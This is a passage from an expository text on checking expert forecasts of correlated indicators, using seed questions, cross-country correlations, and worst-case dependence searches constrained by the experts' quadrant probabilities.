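These tests catch careless answers, but someone who treats every indicator as independent will pass them all, so passing doesn't show that an answer is good. Only seed questions can check accuracy, and there are two ways to get them soon.

Near-term seed questions ask whether two indicators will fall on the same side of the expert's medians within a year, so each question produces a single yes or no. If an expert rightly says 70% where a colleague says 50%, it takes about 80 independent questions to tell them apart with reasonable confidence, which is more than most panels could manage.

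Cross-country seeds are more efficient because the organizers can calculate the correlation from existing data. They might ask, "Across 30 rich countries, what is the correlation between the labor share and the share of benefit claims filed online?" One answer gives as much information about an expert's skill as many yes-or-no outcomes, though the data contain error. With 30 countries, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.14, so a difference of 0.1 between two experts' answers doesn't show which expert is better. These seeds test whether a person can judge how social and economic quantities vary together. The correlations don't describe possible American futures, so they shouldn't go into the forecast for 2050.

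In the last test, which doesn't involve the experts, the analyst keeps the marginal forecasts fixed and searches for the dependence that gives the worst result. Benoumechiara, Michel and colleagues (2018) do this for computer models of industrial equipment in *Detecting and modeling worst-case dependence structures between random inputs*. They try a grid of correlations, simulate the model for each and keep the one with the worst outcome. With many inputs, they build up the dependence step by step, starting with the pairs that matter most. The worst case is often but not always perfect dependence, which one would expect when each input pushes the result in only one direction.

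The worst case depends on the question. For a government that can handle one of these changes but not three, it is lockstep. For a government that would struggle with any one of them, it is the opposite case, in which no two indicators ever pass their thresholds together, because the chance that at least one passes is then highest.

The search is most useful when it is also constrained by the experts' answers. The expert in the previous section gave quadrant probabilities of 70%, 75% and 60%. Her answers describe only the medians, so the search would still give a range of 0 to 10% for the chance that all three pass, the same as if she had said nothing about dependence. An answer about how often income and decisions pass together would lower the upper limit. An analyst can run the search before the interviews end, see which missing answer would narrow the range most, and ask the expert for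 it.
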